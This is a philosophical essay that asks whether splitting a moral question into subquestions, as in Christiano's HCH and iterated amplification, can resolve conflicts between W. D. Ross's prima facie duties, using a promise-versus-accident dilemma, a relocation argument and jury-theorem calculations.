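# Weighing conflicting duties when moral deliberation is split into subquestions

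## Conflicting duties and divided questions

Moral pluralism is the view that people have several basic duties that do not all derive from a single principle. Its best-known modern form comes from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971), who held that duties such as keeping a promise and helping someone in need can conflict, and that no rule determines which takes priority. Factored cognition, a much newer idea from artificial intelligence research, is a way to answer a question that is too large for one person. She splits it into small subquestions, gives each one to a copy of herself or a machine that imitates her, and uses the replies to build her own answer. When the large question is a moral one, splitting it up may identify every duty involved, but someone still has to judge which duty takes priority.

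### Ross's list of duties

*The Right and the Good* (Ross, 1930) argues against two theories. Kant held that certain duties, such as telling the truth and paying debts, never give way to a duty like relieving distress. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible, so any apparent conflict of duties is settled by asking which act produces more. Ross thought both theories were too simple to fit the facts. He held, against Kant, that it is sometimes right to lie or to break a promise. He objected to Moore's theory because other people are not only possible recipients of benefits but also our creditors, friends, parents and people to whom we have promised things, and each of these relations gives rise to a duty.

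His list has six numbered heads, and he divides the first in two, which makes seven kinds of duty.

| Duty | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise the agent has made, including the implied promise not to lie that comes with entering a conversation |
| Reparation | A wrong the agent has done |
| Gratitude | Services that others have done the agent |
| Justice | A distribution of happiness, actual or possible, that does not match what people deserve |
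| Beneficence | The fact that the agent can make other people better off in virtue, intelligence or pleasure |
| Self-improvement | The fact that the agent can improve her own virtue or intelligence |
| Non-maleficence | The fact that an act would injure someone |

Ross offered the list "without claiming completeness or finality", and within a few pages he shortened it himself. He argued that beneficence and self-improvement rest on the same ground, since knowledge is equally good whoever has it. Justice also falls under the general duty to bring about good, though the good is of a different kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts only five basic duties: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, beneficence and non-maleficence. The number hardly matters here, because two duties that do not reduce to each other are enough for a conflict.

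Many everyday obligations combine several duties. Ross held that the duty to obey the law rests partly on gratitude for what one has received from one's country; partly on fidelity, because someone who settles in a country knowing that it expects obedience has more or less promised to obey; and partly on beneficence, if the laws do good. This is already a modest division of the question, since it separates a vague obligation into three definite grounds that could be examined separately.

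### Prima facie duty and overall duty

A prima facie duty is a moral consideration, such as having made a promise, that makes an act a duty unless a weightier consideration opposes it. None of Ross's seven is a duty in the ordinary sense, and he apologised for the name. A person's overall duty, which Ross called "duty proper" or "actual duty", is what she ought to do after taking into account every prima facie duty in the situation.

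Ross's prima facie duties are meant to be real, although the Latin phrase unfortunately suggests a first impression that a closer look might dispel. For example, a man who owes a friend money may have just enough either to repay it or to send it to people in distress. Ross thought that, other things being equal, we should pay our debts before we give to charity, though a great enough need could change the answer. Even then, the debt still counts. Ross observed that somebody who rightly breaks a promise feels compunction and recognises that he must somehow make it up to the other person.

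Ross had technical terms for the difference between a prima facie duty and the overall duty. Being a prima facie duty is a "parti-resultant" attribute, which an act has because of one component of its nature, while being the overall duty is a "toti-resultant" attribute, which it has because of its whole nature. The terms are useful for dividing moral work. A stranger who sees only the loan agreement can tell that there is a prima facie duty to repay, but not whether repaying is the overall duty.

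Ross compared prima facie duties to forces in mechanics. A body attracted by another tends to move towards it, but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. The overall duty likewise depends on all the prima facie duties, and the right act is the one, out of all those open to the agent, with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Physics has a rule for adding forces, but Ross thought that no general rule could be given for comparing the stringency of duties, his word for the weight a prima facie duty has in a given situation. He allowed some rough tendencies, for instance that the duty not to harm is more binding than the duty to help. Beyond these, the agent has to judge which of the conflicting duties is more stringent in the situation. Ross was as sure of the principles on his list as he was of the axioms of arithmetic, but he claimed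 only that the verdict in a particular case is a considered opinion.

### A person consulting copies of herself

*Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a non-profit that worked on using machine learning for deliberation, opens with a thought experiment. A person with fifteen minutes and a computer can answer many questions, but probably not one about a branch of physics she has never heard of. She then gets a hundred assistants, each a copy of herself with its own fifteen minutes, all running so fast that she sees every reply at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of the person. If each assistant has a hundred assistants in turn, 10,100 copies work under her and her answer has more than 2,500 hours of thought behind it, though nobody has spent more than fifteen minutes. Ought uses "factored cognition" for any mechanism like this, in which reasoning breaks down into "many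 small and mostly independent tasks".

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want), had already taken the idea to its limit. He described a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on forever. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He proposed it in 2016 as the best way he knew to precisely define a person's enlightened judgment, though he said it had plenty of problems.

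Nobody can run an endless process, but a finite part of it can be pictured as a tree with the original question at the root. The person there asks subquestions, and each one opens a new node where another copy works, who may ask subquestions of her own. The copies at the leaves answer without consulting anyone. Every copy above them chooses her subquestions and then turns the subanswers into an answer of her own, which is called the combining step. The copies work in isolation. In the version that Ought (2018) presented, a different person works at each node and sees only the question she was given and the replies to what she has asked, though a question can include a pointer to something as long as a book.

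A long sum is the kind of question that a tree of subquestions handles best. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe a puzzle in which every string of six binary digits has a value of −1, 0 or 1. The question asks for the total value of all strings that fit a pattern such as `0**1**`, where each star stands for either digit. This pattern has four stars, so sixteen strings fit it. The root asks for the total with the first star replaced by 0, then for the total with it replaced by 1, and adds the two replies. The nodes below do the same with the second star, and so on down to the leaves, which each look up the value of one complete string. The whole tree does fifteen additions, with at most one at each node.

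Adding two small numbers is easier than answering the original question. It helps that every node uses the same rule and that everyone knows it beforehand. It also helps that a subtotal of 3 adds 3 to the total whatever the other subtotals are, so the node above doesn't need to know which strings produced it or what the other assistant will report.

It is harder to say how well the method works beyond arithmetic. Ought pointed out that a tree of this kind can in principle run any algorithm. If it fails on a problem, that will be because people who each work briefly on a small part cannot together find the right steps.

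### From the tree to a trained model

If each node in the tree has a hundred assistants, the fifth level down would need ten billion copies, more than the world's population. Christiano proposed solving this by training a machine-learning model to do what the assisted person does.

Christiano and colleagues describe a training process in which each round begins with a person, H, receiving a question. H asks the current model, X, a subquestion that would help answer it. After a fixed number of subquestions and replies, H gives a final answer. In this first half of the round, called amplification, H and several copies of X together do better than X could alone. X then trains on many such pairs of questions and final answers until it can predict the answer directly from the question, without subquestions. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a short outline of Christiano's scheme, calls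 this second half distillation. The new model becomes H's assistant for the next round.

At first X replies at random, which doesn't help H, so X learns to answer only the questions that H can answer alone. H can then use X's answers to these simple questions to answer slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a very large team of copies of H. The outline compares this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves, a slow search through possible continuations improved on them, and the network then learned to predict what the search would choose.

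Unlike Go, which has a winner, amplification has no outside measure of a good answer. The only standard is in how H combines the replies, and Christiano and colleagues note that combining them usually involves value judgments as well as facts.

Their evidence that the loop works was encouraging but narrow. They tested it on five algorithmic puzzles, including the starred sum, with a hand-written program in H's place. The model learned almost as fast as one that trained on the correct answers. Training took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the program per puzzle, compared with tens of millions of solved examples for ordinary training. But someone had worked out in advance how to split each puzzle, and the paper acknowledges that such experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world problems. The outline also requires that each round of training preserve what H values,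 and that at least some people be able to solve problems of any difficulty, given enough time and enough capable assistants.

Distillation also discards the tree of subquestions. The trained model need not retrace them, and it may learn to treat a problem as a whole. Even a judgment that a tree had managed to divide could therefore become a single step in the trained model.

### Moral questions in the tree

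One reason to put a moral question to such a tree is to find out what a person would think if she had the time. Ross believed that reflection makes us more likely to do our duty, though never certain of it. He told the agent to study the situation as fully as she can before she judges, but he also recognized that any act has countless effects on countless people, and that probably no act benefits one person without harming another. No one can trace all those effects in an afternoon, but ten thousand copies of her could trace many more of them, and the result would arguably be her own judgment, since she would have taken every step herself. Ought similarly aimed to capture the reasoning that people would endorse, and to build systems that stay uncertain wherever people are uncertain.

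Others hope the method will do more than report what someone already half believes. In a post for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei described it as a way to train systems on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly. The 2018 paper includes economic policy among its examples, and much of economic policy is moral. These two hopes call for different tests. A tree meant to deliver Hugh's considered judgment fails when it departs from what Hugh would conclude on reflection. If the tree is meant to improve on Hugh's judgment, departures are welcome, but someone has to explain what makes them improvements.

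In either case, the subanswers must be combined into a verdict, and Christiano and colleagues give an example where adding them up is not enough. A city must choose between two designs for its public transit. The person at the root of the tree asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what might go wrong with each. Usefulness is then divided into questions about particular routes and groups of passengers, and cost into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption. Patient copies could answer most of these, but someone must then decide how much a badly served neighbourhood counts against a cheaper line. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this step requires value judgments about how to compare benefits and which risks to accept. They hope the model will learn these judgments along with everything else, and eventually help to make them.

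The man with the debt could also send out subquestions. One copy could establish what he promised and when the money is due, another how badly his friend needs it, and a third what the charity would do with the same sum. Suppose their answers gave him a full and accurate description of every prima facie duty in the case. Who would then weigh those duties, and could that task be divided too?

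## A promise against an accident: why Ross gives no rule

Ross illustrates weighing with an easy case. He has promised to meet a friend at a particular time for some trivial purpose, and finds that by breaking the appointment he could prevent a serious accident or help its victims. He thinks he should break it, and expects everyone to agree. His explanation is that he has a prima facie duty to keep the promise and another to relieve distress, and that in these circumstances relieving distress is "more of a duty". He rejects the explanation Moore would give, that he should break the promise because helping produces more good.

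The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a version in which the friend is waiting for coffee and the agent has taken a first-aid course. Meeting the friend keeps the promise but leaves the victims untreated, while treating them breaks the promise. The agent weighs the considerations for and against each act, then compares the results. With only two acts, every consideration for one counts against the other, so the agent only has to decide whether the victims' need outweighs the promise. Ross judges that it does, but the procedure that identifies this question doesn't help him answer it.

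Since Moore would also help the victims, Ross needs cases where the two explanations lead to different verdicts. In his first case, keeping the promise and helping a stranger would do exactly the same amount of good. Ross would keep the promise without hesitation, though on Moore's theory there is no reason to prefer it.

### A thousand units against a thousand and one

Suppose that keeping a promise to A would give A 1,000 units of good, and that another act would give 1,001 units to B, to whom the agent has promised nothing. The two acts are otherwise equally valuable. Moore's theory requires the agent to help B. Ross thinks that hardly anyone would accept this on reflection, and that only a "much greater disparity" would justify breaking the promise. He assumes only that good comes in definite amounts, whether or not we can measure them.

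In a second version, the 1,001 units would also go to A, through some act other than the promised one. Ross would still keep the promise, because A has a claim to the particular service that the agent promised. Ross therefore isn't just favouring one person over another. He then removes the promise from the example and supposes that A is a very good man and B a very bad one. One extra unit still doesn't justify helping B, because the duty of justice favours A.

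A utilitarian can reply that broken promises damage trust. Let x be the good that keeping the promise does for general confidence in promises, and y the harm that breaking it does. Keeping the promise then produces 1,000 + x and breaking it 1,001 − y, so keeping it probably does more good. Ross answers by raising the benefit to B to 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is as small as one likes. Breaking the promise now produces 1,000 + x + z, slightly more than keeping it, so the utilitarian has to recommend breaking it. Ross also imagines two men dying together alone, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking that promise can't affect general confidence, but Ross doesn't believe that this cancels the duty to keep it.

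These cases are effective against a utilitarian who values promises only for their effects, but less so against one who counts a broken promise as bad in itself, a reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as compelling. But the second utilitarian must still say how bad a broken promise is compared with an untreated injury, which requires the same weighing.

Together, the accident and the thousand units rule out any strict ranking of the two duties. If promises always came first, the agent would have to leave the victims and go for coffee. If beneficence always came first, a single extra unit of good would justify breaking a promise. A subtler rule could still fit both cases. One such rule adds a fixed 200 units to the good that keeping a promise would do. The agent should then break the promise to A only to do more than 1,200 units of good, and a promise that would do 10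 units of good only to do more than 210. Another rule multiplies the good by 1.2, which is one way to develop the philosopher David Phillips's idea that promising intensifies a reason we already have to benefit someone. The thresholds are then 1,200 and 12, so the two rules agree about the promise to A but differ widely about the small one. Both rules are invented for illustration. Ross never says how large the disparity must be, or whether it should grow with the size of the promise.

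### What makes an act right and how anyone can tell

Two of Ross's claims are easy to confuse because he makes them so close together. He says that the right act has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over wrongness, and a few pages later he calls this balance the "ground" of the act's actual rightness. This is a claim about what makes an act right. He also says that we have no general rules for comparing the stringency of duties, which is a claim about what we can know. Both claims can be true, just as Moore could think that the right act is the one that produces the most good even though no one can trace all the consequences of an act.

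Ross's comparison of duties with forces is part of his account of what makes an act right. It lets him treat the principles of duty as exceptionless, like the law of gravitation, even though keeping a promise is sometimes wrong overall. But he warns against taking the comparison too far, because a force causes motion, whereas being a lie doesn't cause an act to be wrong. He finds a closer parallel in geometry. Just as a triangle with two equal sides must have two equal angles, whatever its area, an act that keeps a promise must be prima facie right, whatever else is true of it.

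Overall duty is different because no general description, such as "keeping a promise", guarantees that an act is right. Ross therefore called overall duty toti-resultant, meaning that it depends on the act's whole nature. He admitted in a footnote that "whole" was an overstatement, since an act starts many things that make no difference to whether it is right. But he added that we can't dismiss any of them without considering it first.

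Ross compares judging an act to judging a poem. Nobody works out how beautiful a poem is as a whole by reasoning logically from its particular beauties and defects. Similarly, even if an agent knew exactly how much an act would help her benefactors and harm other people, no principle would let her conclude from those facts that the act was right.

Ross's comparison is about how we judge poems, and it would hold even if the beauty of a poem were in fact the sum of its parts. A line may be beautiful only because of the line before it, but Ross doesn't say that a promise similarly gains or loses weight depending on which other duties are present.

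### Whether overall duty is a sum

Olsen (2015), in *Variations on Some Rossian Themes*, argues that Ross did have a general principle. On this reading, an act's total prima facie rightness is the sum of the strengths of all the duties to do it, and its total prima facie wrongness is the same sum for the duties not to do it. An act is obligatory if, and because, its total rightness minus its total wrongness is greater than that of any alternative. Olsen concludes that Ross was no more a particularist about overall duty (roughly, someone who denies that general principles determine it) than a utilitarian or a Kantian is.

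Ross also wrote, less carefully, that the agent should look for the duty that is "more incumbent than any other", as if the strongest single duty always determines the right act. Olsen tests this with a case in which one duty of strength 5 favours an act and two duties, of strengths 4 and 3, favour the alternative. The strongest duty favours the first act, but the sum favours the second by 7 to 5, and Olsen thinks the second is surely right. Markosian (2009), in *Rossian Minimalism*, gives a more lopsided example, with ten duties of strength 5 on one side and one of strength 6 on the other.

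These examples show that several duties can jointly defeat a stronger one, though not that their strengths add up. Ross says that duties can reinforce each other, as when people who have taken part in an unjust economic system owe reparation as well as justice. But two duties of strengths 4 and 3 could reinforce each other and still have a joint strength of only 6, perhaps because they overlap. His phrase "greatest balance" would fit that just as well as it fits addition. There is good evidence that Ross had some general principle, but much less evidence that it was addition.

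Markosian, who sets aside what Ross intended, describes a case where simply adding up the weights of duties seems to give the wrong answer. Someone has promised two billion people that he will put his right shoe on first this morning. He then learns that an alien will kill an innocent person unless he starts with the left. Clearly he should start with the left shoe. But if every promise has some weight, however slight, enough of them will outweigh a life. Markosian suggests sorting duties into types and adding only within each type, so that lesser duties matter only when the more serious ones are tied. He offers this as one repair among several and isn't sure which is best. This repair brings back a strict ranking, at least between types, and whoever sorts the duties has to weigh them in advance, deciding which ones no number of lesser duties could outweigh.

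Adding up violations of duty also requires numbers. On Markosian's own theory, the right act is the one that least violates the agent's prima facie duties. He suggests multiplying the strength of each violated duty by the degree of violation, from 0 to 1, and adding the results, so that arriving ten minutes late for lunch counts for less than arriving twenty minutes late. But he leaves the relation "stronger than" undefined, and ranking duties by strength is not enough for a sum. Someone may know that a promise is stronger than a debt of gratitude, and the debt stronger than a chance to do a small kindness, without knowing whether the last two together outweigh the promise. To know that, she must know how much fulfilment of one duty makes up for a given breach of another. So even if Olsen is right, finding the numbers is harder than adding them. If one copy of the agent rated the promise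 and another rated the accident, they would have to use the same scale, and Ross doesn't provide one.

### The rankings Ross allows

Ross does attribute a great deal of stringency to the duties he calls duties of perfect obligation: keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning services. These normally come before simply doing good. So does the duty not to injure others, since we don't in general think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give alms to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Ross would surely have put not harming ahead of promises, reparation and gratitude, though he never said so. This ordering doesn't settle whether a promise normally comes before a debt of gratitude, and a large enough benefit can outweigh a duty that normally comes before doing good. For everything else Ross quotes Aristotle: "The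 decision rests with perception."

McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, argues that even these rankings may be unnecessary. Killing one person to save another ends one life and saves one, so beneficence favours neither course. The duty not to harm counts against killing, while nothing similar counts against letting the other person die. Killing is therefore wrong, and we can explain this by supposing only that not harming and doing good are separate duties, without ranking either above the other. Similarly, in the case of the thousand units, beneficence favours B by a single unit, and the promise only has to outweigh that.

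One of Ross's remarks is harder to explain this way. He says that beneficence wins "when and only when" the good at stake is very great and the promise "comparatively trivial". If he means trivial compared with the good at stake, he is repeating himself. If he means trivial compared with other promises, then no amount of good could justify breaking a solemn one. McNaughton thinks the second reading is more natural but finds the view unattractive, since most of us believe it could be right to break even a solemn promise. The accident example doesn't help us choose between the readings, because the promise in it is trivial in both senses.

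Desaulniers (2006), in *Rossian Moral Pluralism*, defends the rankings against McNaughton. She observes that people feel a stronger need to make amends to someone they have hurt than to someone they have failed to help, and takes this as a sign that not harming is the more stringent duty. But this doesn't settle the matter, because we would expect the same feelings if hurting someone went against two duties, not harming and doing good, while failing to help went against only one.

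The weight of a single duty can also vary from case to case. In his later book, *Foundations of Ethics*, Ross held that a promise to visit a sick friend binds more strongly than a promise to go to the theatre, because the thing promised is more valuable. An explicit promise binds more than a casual one, and a recent promise more than an old one, since both parties are more aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this suits the utilitarian rather well, because she already counts value and disappointed expectations. It also means that the words of a promise aren't enough to show how much it weighs. The person weighing it has to know what the friend stands to lose, which is partly a question about doing good.

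### The complaint that Ross leaves no method

Critics have wanted more than rough tendencies. John Rawls complained in 1971 that without reasonable criteria for weighing principles against each other, rational discussion comes to an end, and that such a theory is "but half a conception". His own theory of justice ranks a principle about basic rights above one about the distribution of benefits and burdens, so that no gain under the second can justify violating the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Ross's behalf that this ranking is too absolute, since a trivial violation of rights might be justified if it brought a massive benefit to the worst off. A priority rule for promises would have the same defect, because it would require keeping the promise even when that meant leaving the accident victims without help.

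Brad Hooker's complaint is more modest and harder to answer. Hooker is a rule-consequentialist, who judges moral rules by the consequences of adopting them. Desaulniers reports his argument that, other things being equal, a theory is better if it helps more with unsettled moral questions, and that Ross's theory helps too little. His example is euthanasia, which means killing someone or letting them die for their own good. The duty not to injure others seems to forbid the killing, even when it would spare a patient a terrible death. If a follower of Ross revises that duty because the revision would do more good, Hooker thinks she has become a rule-consequentialist. The philosopher Berys Gaut replied that she can count consequences without thinking that nothing else counts. That is a good answer to the charge that pluralism collapses into rule-consequentialism, but it doesn't settle how much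 the consequences should count in the patient's case.

Ross foresees the complaint and replies that his opponents are no better off. Moore and Rashdall think that several different things are good, so they must sometimes choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure. They can offer only an opinion, with no logical basis, that one is the greater good. Ross sees no reason to prefer this to an opinion that one duty is more urgent than another. The reply works against Moore, but not against a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good and so never has to make this choice. Ross tells the hedonist that our acts affect people's pleasure in such endlessly varied ways that her test only seems simple. He is also reluctant to rest his case on his opponents' difficulties, and adds that we have no reason to expect all our duties to have the same ground.

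Ross did give a strict rule for comparing some goods. He held that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. It follows that a world full of pain is better than a world full of pleasure if the pleasant world has slightly less virtue, say because of one more minor sin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this hard to believe and suggests that Ross should have made his theory of value as flexible as his theory of duty. The rule removes the need to weigh virtue against pleasure, but it is much less plausible than his untidy judgments about promises.

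In Ross's defence, McNaughton argues that critics expect too much of moral theory. In a passage that Desaulniers quotes, he says that its job is to find the general account of our duties that gives the best overall picture of our moral thinking, and that it won't resolve puzzling conflicts. Desaulniers objects that Ross expected more of moral theory than this. Ross does tell the agent to study the situation before she decides, but this is advice on how to prepare for the judgment. He calls the sense of duty that follows "highly fallible" but also the only guide we have, so a procedure offered as the missing method would have to improve on that guide, not just use it more often.

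Gaut suggested that someone who can't decide whether to break a promise to Jack in order to help needy Jill should develop her own moral experience and consult people who have more of it. At some point, he thought, she has to appeal to judges instead of principles, and some cases may have no definite answer. Desaulniers rejects this, because experts are as fallible as anyone else and are not in the agent's situation, and because Ross insisted on "the highly personal character of duty". But fallibility would disqualify the agent too. And Ross's phrase concerns who receives the good, whether a benefactor, someone we have made a promise to, or a stranger, not who should judge. Nothing in his theory prevents a well-informed outsider from weighing the promise against the accident, as long as she remembers that the agent made this promise to this friend and doesn't treat it as just another quantity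 of good.

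## The same dilemma in an amplification tree

Suppose the woman on her way to coffee can pause time when she comes across the accident and consult a tree of copies of herself. She sits at the root and asks whether she should stay and help or go and meet her friend. She and every copy below her have fifteen minutes each to answer, and the copies can look up any ordinary fact they need. The table shows one way to divide the question, with invented details.

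| Subquestion from the root | Further questions from the copy who receives it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did I promise? | What exactly did I say? Can I reach my friend and ask whether she minds? | To be at the café at four. It was a casual promise, and her phone is off. |
| What will my friend lose if I don't come? | How long will she wait? Did she give up anything to be there? | Half an hour, and she will be annoyed. |
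| Who needs help, and how badly? | Is the bleeding dangerous? What could someone with a first-aid course do about it? | A cyclist with a deep cut in his leg. Steady pressure on the wound might save his life. |
| Can anyone else help? | When will the ambulance arrive? What do the bystanders know? | The ambulance will take twenty minutes, and neither of the two bystanders knows first aid. |
| Which prima facie duties apply? | Did I cause the accident? Do I owe either of them for a past service? | Fidelity to the friend and beneficence towards the cyclist. I didn't cause the accident, so I owe him no reparation. |

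This part of the question divides well because each copy can recognise a prima facie duty from her own part of the case, like the stranger who sees only the loan agreement. The copy who looks into the promise, for example, doesn't need to know about the cyclist. But the overall duty depends on all the parts, and only the woman at the root has all the answers.

She still has to decide whether the cyclist's need outweighs the promise. That takes her a second, but it took Ross no longer without assistants, so little of her speed is due to the tree.

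Now suppose the friend is in a hospital waiting room, about to hear whether she has cancer, and the woman has solemnly promised to be there. The cyclist has a broken wrist. He is frightened and in pain but in no danger, and the ambulance will take an hour. The copies answer as accurately as before, but the woman hesitates. More facts might settle the matter. The promise matters less if the friend's sister is already with her, and the first aid matters less if a splint would barely reduce the pain. But the copies may report that the friend is alone and that a splint would help a good deal. The woman then knows everything relevant about the promise and the injury, but still has to decide which matters more.

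### Handing the question on

She could write out all the answers and ask a copy, as one more subquestion, which of these duties is weightier. The copy is the same person, with the same facts, the same fifteen minutes and the same right to ask assistants. If she could think of nothing better than to pass the question on, the copy will probably pass it on too.

In a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), Vaniver observed that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, he builds "an infinite tower that never does any work". The definition of HCH doesn't settle his dilemma, since it only requires that he and the machine agree. If Hugh repeats the machine's answers, a machine that always favours the promise satisfies the definition, and so does one that always favours the cyclist. Another commenter, cousin_it, worried more generally that the definition might have many solutions,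 some of them weird. Christiano agreed that it has no unique solution when the chain of questions never ends, and said he wouldn't count on any method to find a good one by magic.

Richard Kennaway, in the same discussion, suggested that Hugh should ask only questions that are smaller, in some definite sense, than the one he received, and do the rest of the work himself. The starred sum meets this condition because each question has one star fewer than the one above it. Questions about the cyclist's wrist and the friend's sister are also smaller than the woman's question. But if Hugh passes on "Which duty is weightier here?" unchanged, the question is no smaller, and in a finite tree the last copy to receive it has to answer it alone. Kennaway added that even a well-ordered tree only gives the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but faster. That seems right about the weighing, but speed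 matters a great deal for the facts, since the woman doesn't have a year to spend on research.

### The relocation argument

A tree might only move the hard part of a moral question somewhere else. We can state this suspicion as a seven-step argument.

1. What the woman ought to do depends on which of her conflicting prima facie duties is more stringent in this situation.
2. No rule derives that comparison from a description of the duties, so someone has to judge it.
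3. Every subquestion either leaves the comparison out or asks for it.
4. Answers to subquestions that leave it out don't settle it, however many there are.
5. A copy who receives a subquestion that asks for it has to make the same judgment, with the same abilities and the same facts.
6. Therefore, in any finite tree that reaches a verdict, some copy makes the comparison whole.
7. The copy who makes it there finds it no easier than the woman would have found it without the tree.

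If all this is right, the tree changes where the weighing happens and does nothing to make it easier.

Step 2 is Ross's denial of rules, so the argument won't persuade anyone who has a rule for adding up the strengths of duties and the numbers to put into it. Step 3 is open to doubt because a subquestion could cover part of the comparison, such as how serious the promise is on its own. Comparing the duties in pairs doesn't produce a smaller question here, since there are only two duties.

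Step 6 is no objection to the moral tree by itself, because it also applies to trees that work perfectly well. Rafael Harth, who has written a series of essays on factored cognition, points out that schemes of this kind always include a step that is "by definition non-decomposable". In HCH, that step is solving a problem once the answers from below are available, and one person does it entirely in their head. Even in the starred sum, some copy has to add two subtotals, and nobody divides that addition any further. The sum works because the undivided step is much easier than the original question, so the case against the moral tree has to rest on step 7.

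Harth also suggests how to test a claim like step 7. A solver gets help from an oracle that can solve slightly easier problems, and the test is how fast the difficulty of the solver's task grows as the problem gets harder. In the starred sum it hardly grows at all, because the root only adds two numbers even when the pattern has twenty stars and covers more than a million strings.

Whether copies can help with a moral question depends on what makes it hard. If an official has to decide whether to break a confidentiality agreement to publish the risks of a drug, most of the difficulty may lie in finding out what the drug does to thousands of patients. Copies can take over that work, and the official's own task stays about the same size. For the woman with the friend in hospital, the facts are clear, but her duties are closely matched. An oracle for easier dilemmas could tell her that a severed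 artery would justify leaving her friend alone and that a grazed knee wouldn't, but she already knows that. The dilemmas whose answers would help her are about as hard as her own.

Step 7 is therefore false if it refers to the whole question of what to do, because having the facts puts a person in a better position to answer. It is much more plausible if it refers only to weighing. The tree may make the weighing harder. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, explained on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* that each node computes its answer from the answers below it, plus "a short bit of human reasoning". If forty copies each report a different consideration about the friend and the cyclist, combining them into one judgment may take more than a short bit of reasoning.

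### Help that stops short of a verdict

A copy can help the woman without telling her which duty takes priority. She might write down a provisional verdict, such as that she should go to the hospital, and ask for the best objection. One copy may remind her that she told the cyclist she would stay, so she can add this second promise to her list of duties before she weighs them again. Another copy may object that she is making too much of her friend's loneliness. That objection is a judgment about weight, and she has to decide whether to believe it.

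Copies can also compare the verdict with her verdicts on similar cases. Perhaps she would stay with the cyclist if the friend were waiting for news about a job, or leave him if he had only sprained his wrist. If the verdicts are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, though the inconsistency doesn't show which.

A tree can check for bias more easily than a single person can. The woman might suspect that she favours the hospital because she read about her friend first, or favours the cyclist because she dreads the waiting room. She can give one copy the facts in the opposite order, and if the verdict changes, she has found a distortion. She can give another copy a version in which the friend is waiting somewhere pleasant. Each copy sees the case for the first time, whereas the woman can't forget what she has already read.

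This only works for features that she already knows to be irrelevant. Suppose the verdict changes when, in the copy, the person in hospital is a stranger and someone else made them the promise. A utilitarian might call that a bias, while Ross would say that the woman's own promise creates the duty. To decide which changes to a case shouldn't matter, she needs some of the moral judgment that she hoped to check.

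She can also ask how best to think about the problem. Harth doubts that this will help her much, because people usually discover good questions by answering worse ones. A person who thinks about a dilemma for months can switch between asking and answering thousands of times. She may realise only in the second week that she is troubled by how much her friend has come to rely on her. A copy with fifteen minutes can switch only a few times, and must put everything she learns into words for the copy above her, so what she felt when she imagined her friend alone in the waiting room might reach the root as "she would be upset".

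### Five copies and five judges

The woman's last resort is to have the weighing done several times and take a vote. Suppose that five people judge independently and that each is right about 70% of dilemmas. A majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are, and the probability of this is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.837.

The panel is right about 84% of the time, and a panel of twenty-five such judges is right about 98% of the time. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. A tree could therefore improve the weighing without dividing it, since each judge still makes the whole comparison and finds it no easier than before. This is a serious challenge to the relocation argument.

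The calculation depends on the judges making mistakes independently, so that when one overlooks something, the others are no more likely than usual to overlook it too. Copies of one person are a poor choice because they have the same upbringing, friends and blind spots. If the woman underrates promises, all her copies do too.

Suppose her 70% is an average over two sorts of dilemma. In three-quarters of them she leans the right way, and a fresh copy gives the right verdict 90% of the time. In the other quarter she leans the wrong way, and a copy is right only 10% of the time. The average is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. A majority of five copies is right more than 99% of the time in the first sort and less than 1% of the time in the second, or about 75% overall. A thousand copies would do no better than 75%. Voting removes mistakes that vary from one copy to the next, such as those from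 haste or careless reading. But where she leans the wrong way, voting makes the wrong verdict nearly certain, and almost all the copies will agree on it, so she shouldn't put too much trust in a unanimous verdict.

She could try to make the errors less alike by telling one copy to take the cyclist's side and another the friend's. Or she could put different people at the nodes, as in the version of factored cognition that Ought presented. Different people have more varied blind spots, though people from the same society still share many of them, and the verdict would no longer be hers alone. Dilemmas like this also have no answer key, so nobody can check the assumed 70% by counting correct verdicts. If people's errors lean the same way often enough, adding judges makes the panel worse.

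### Ramanujan's intuition

Ross compared judging an act to judging a poem, which makes weighing sound like a kind of intuition. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* raises a similar difficulty for mathematics. Srinivasa Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician famous for results that seemed to come to him from nowhere. He was once given a puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1 to n. The task was to find n and a house x such that the house numbers on one side of x have the same total as those on the other. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction and so on, which solved every problem of this form. He said that he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem, and that when he asked himself which one, the answer came to his mind.

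Zhu accepts that reasoning in explicit verbal steps can verify results like this, since other mathematicians have proved nearly all of Ramanujan's claims. But he sees no reason to think such reasoning could replicate the intuitions that produced them. If HCH can't replicate those intuitions, an AI system that proves theorems in Ramanujan's way might have knowledge that HCH lacks.

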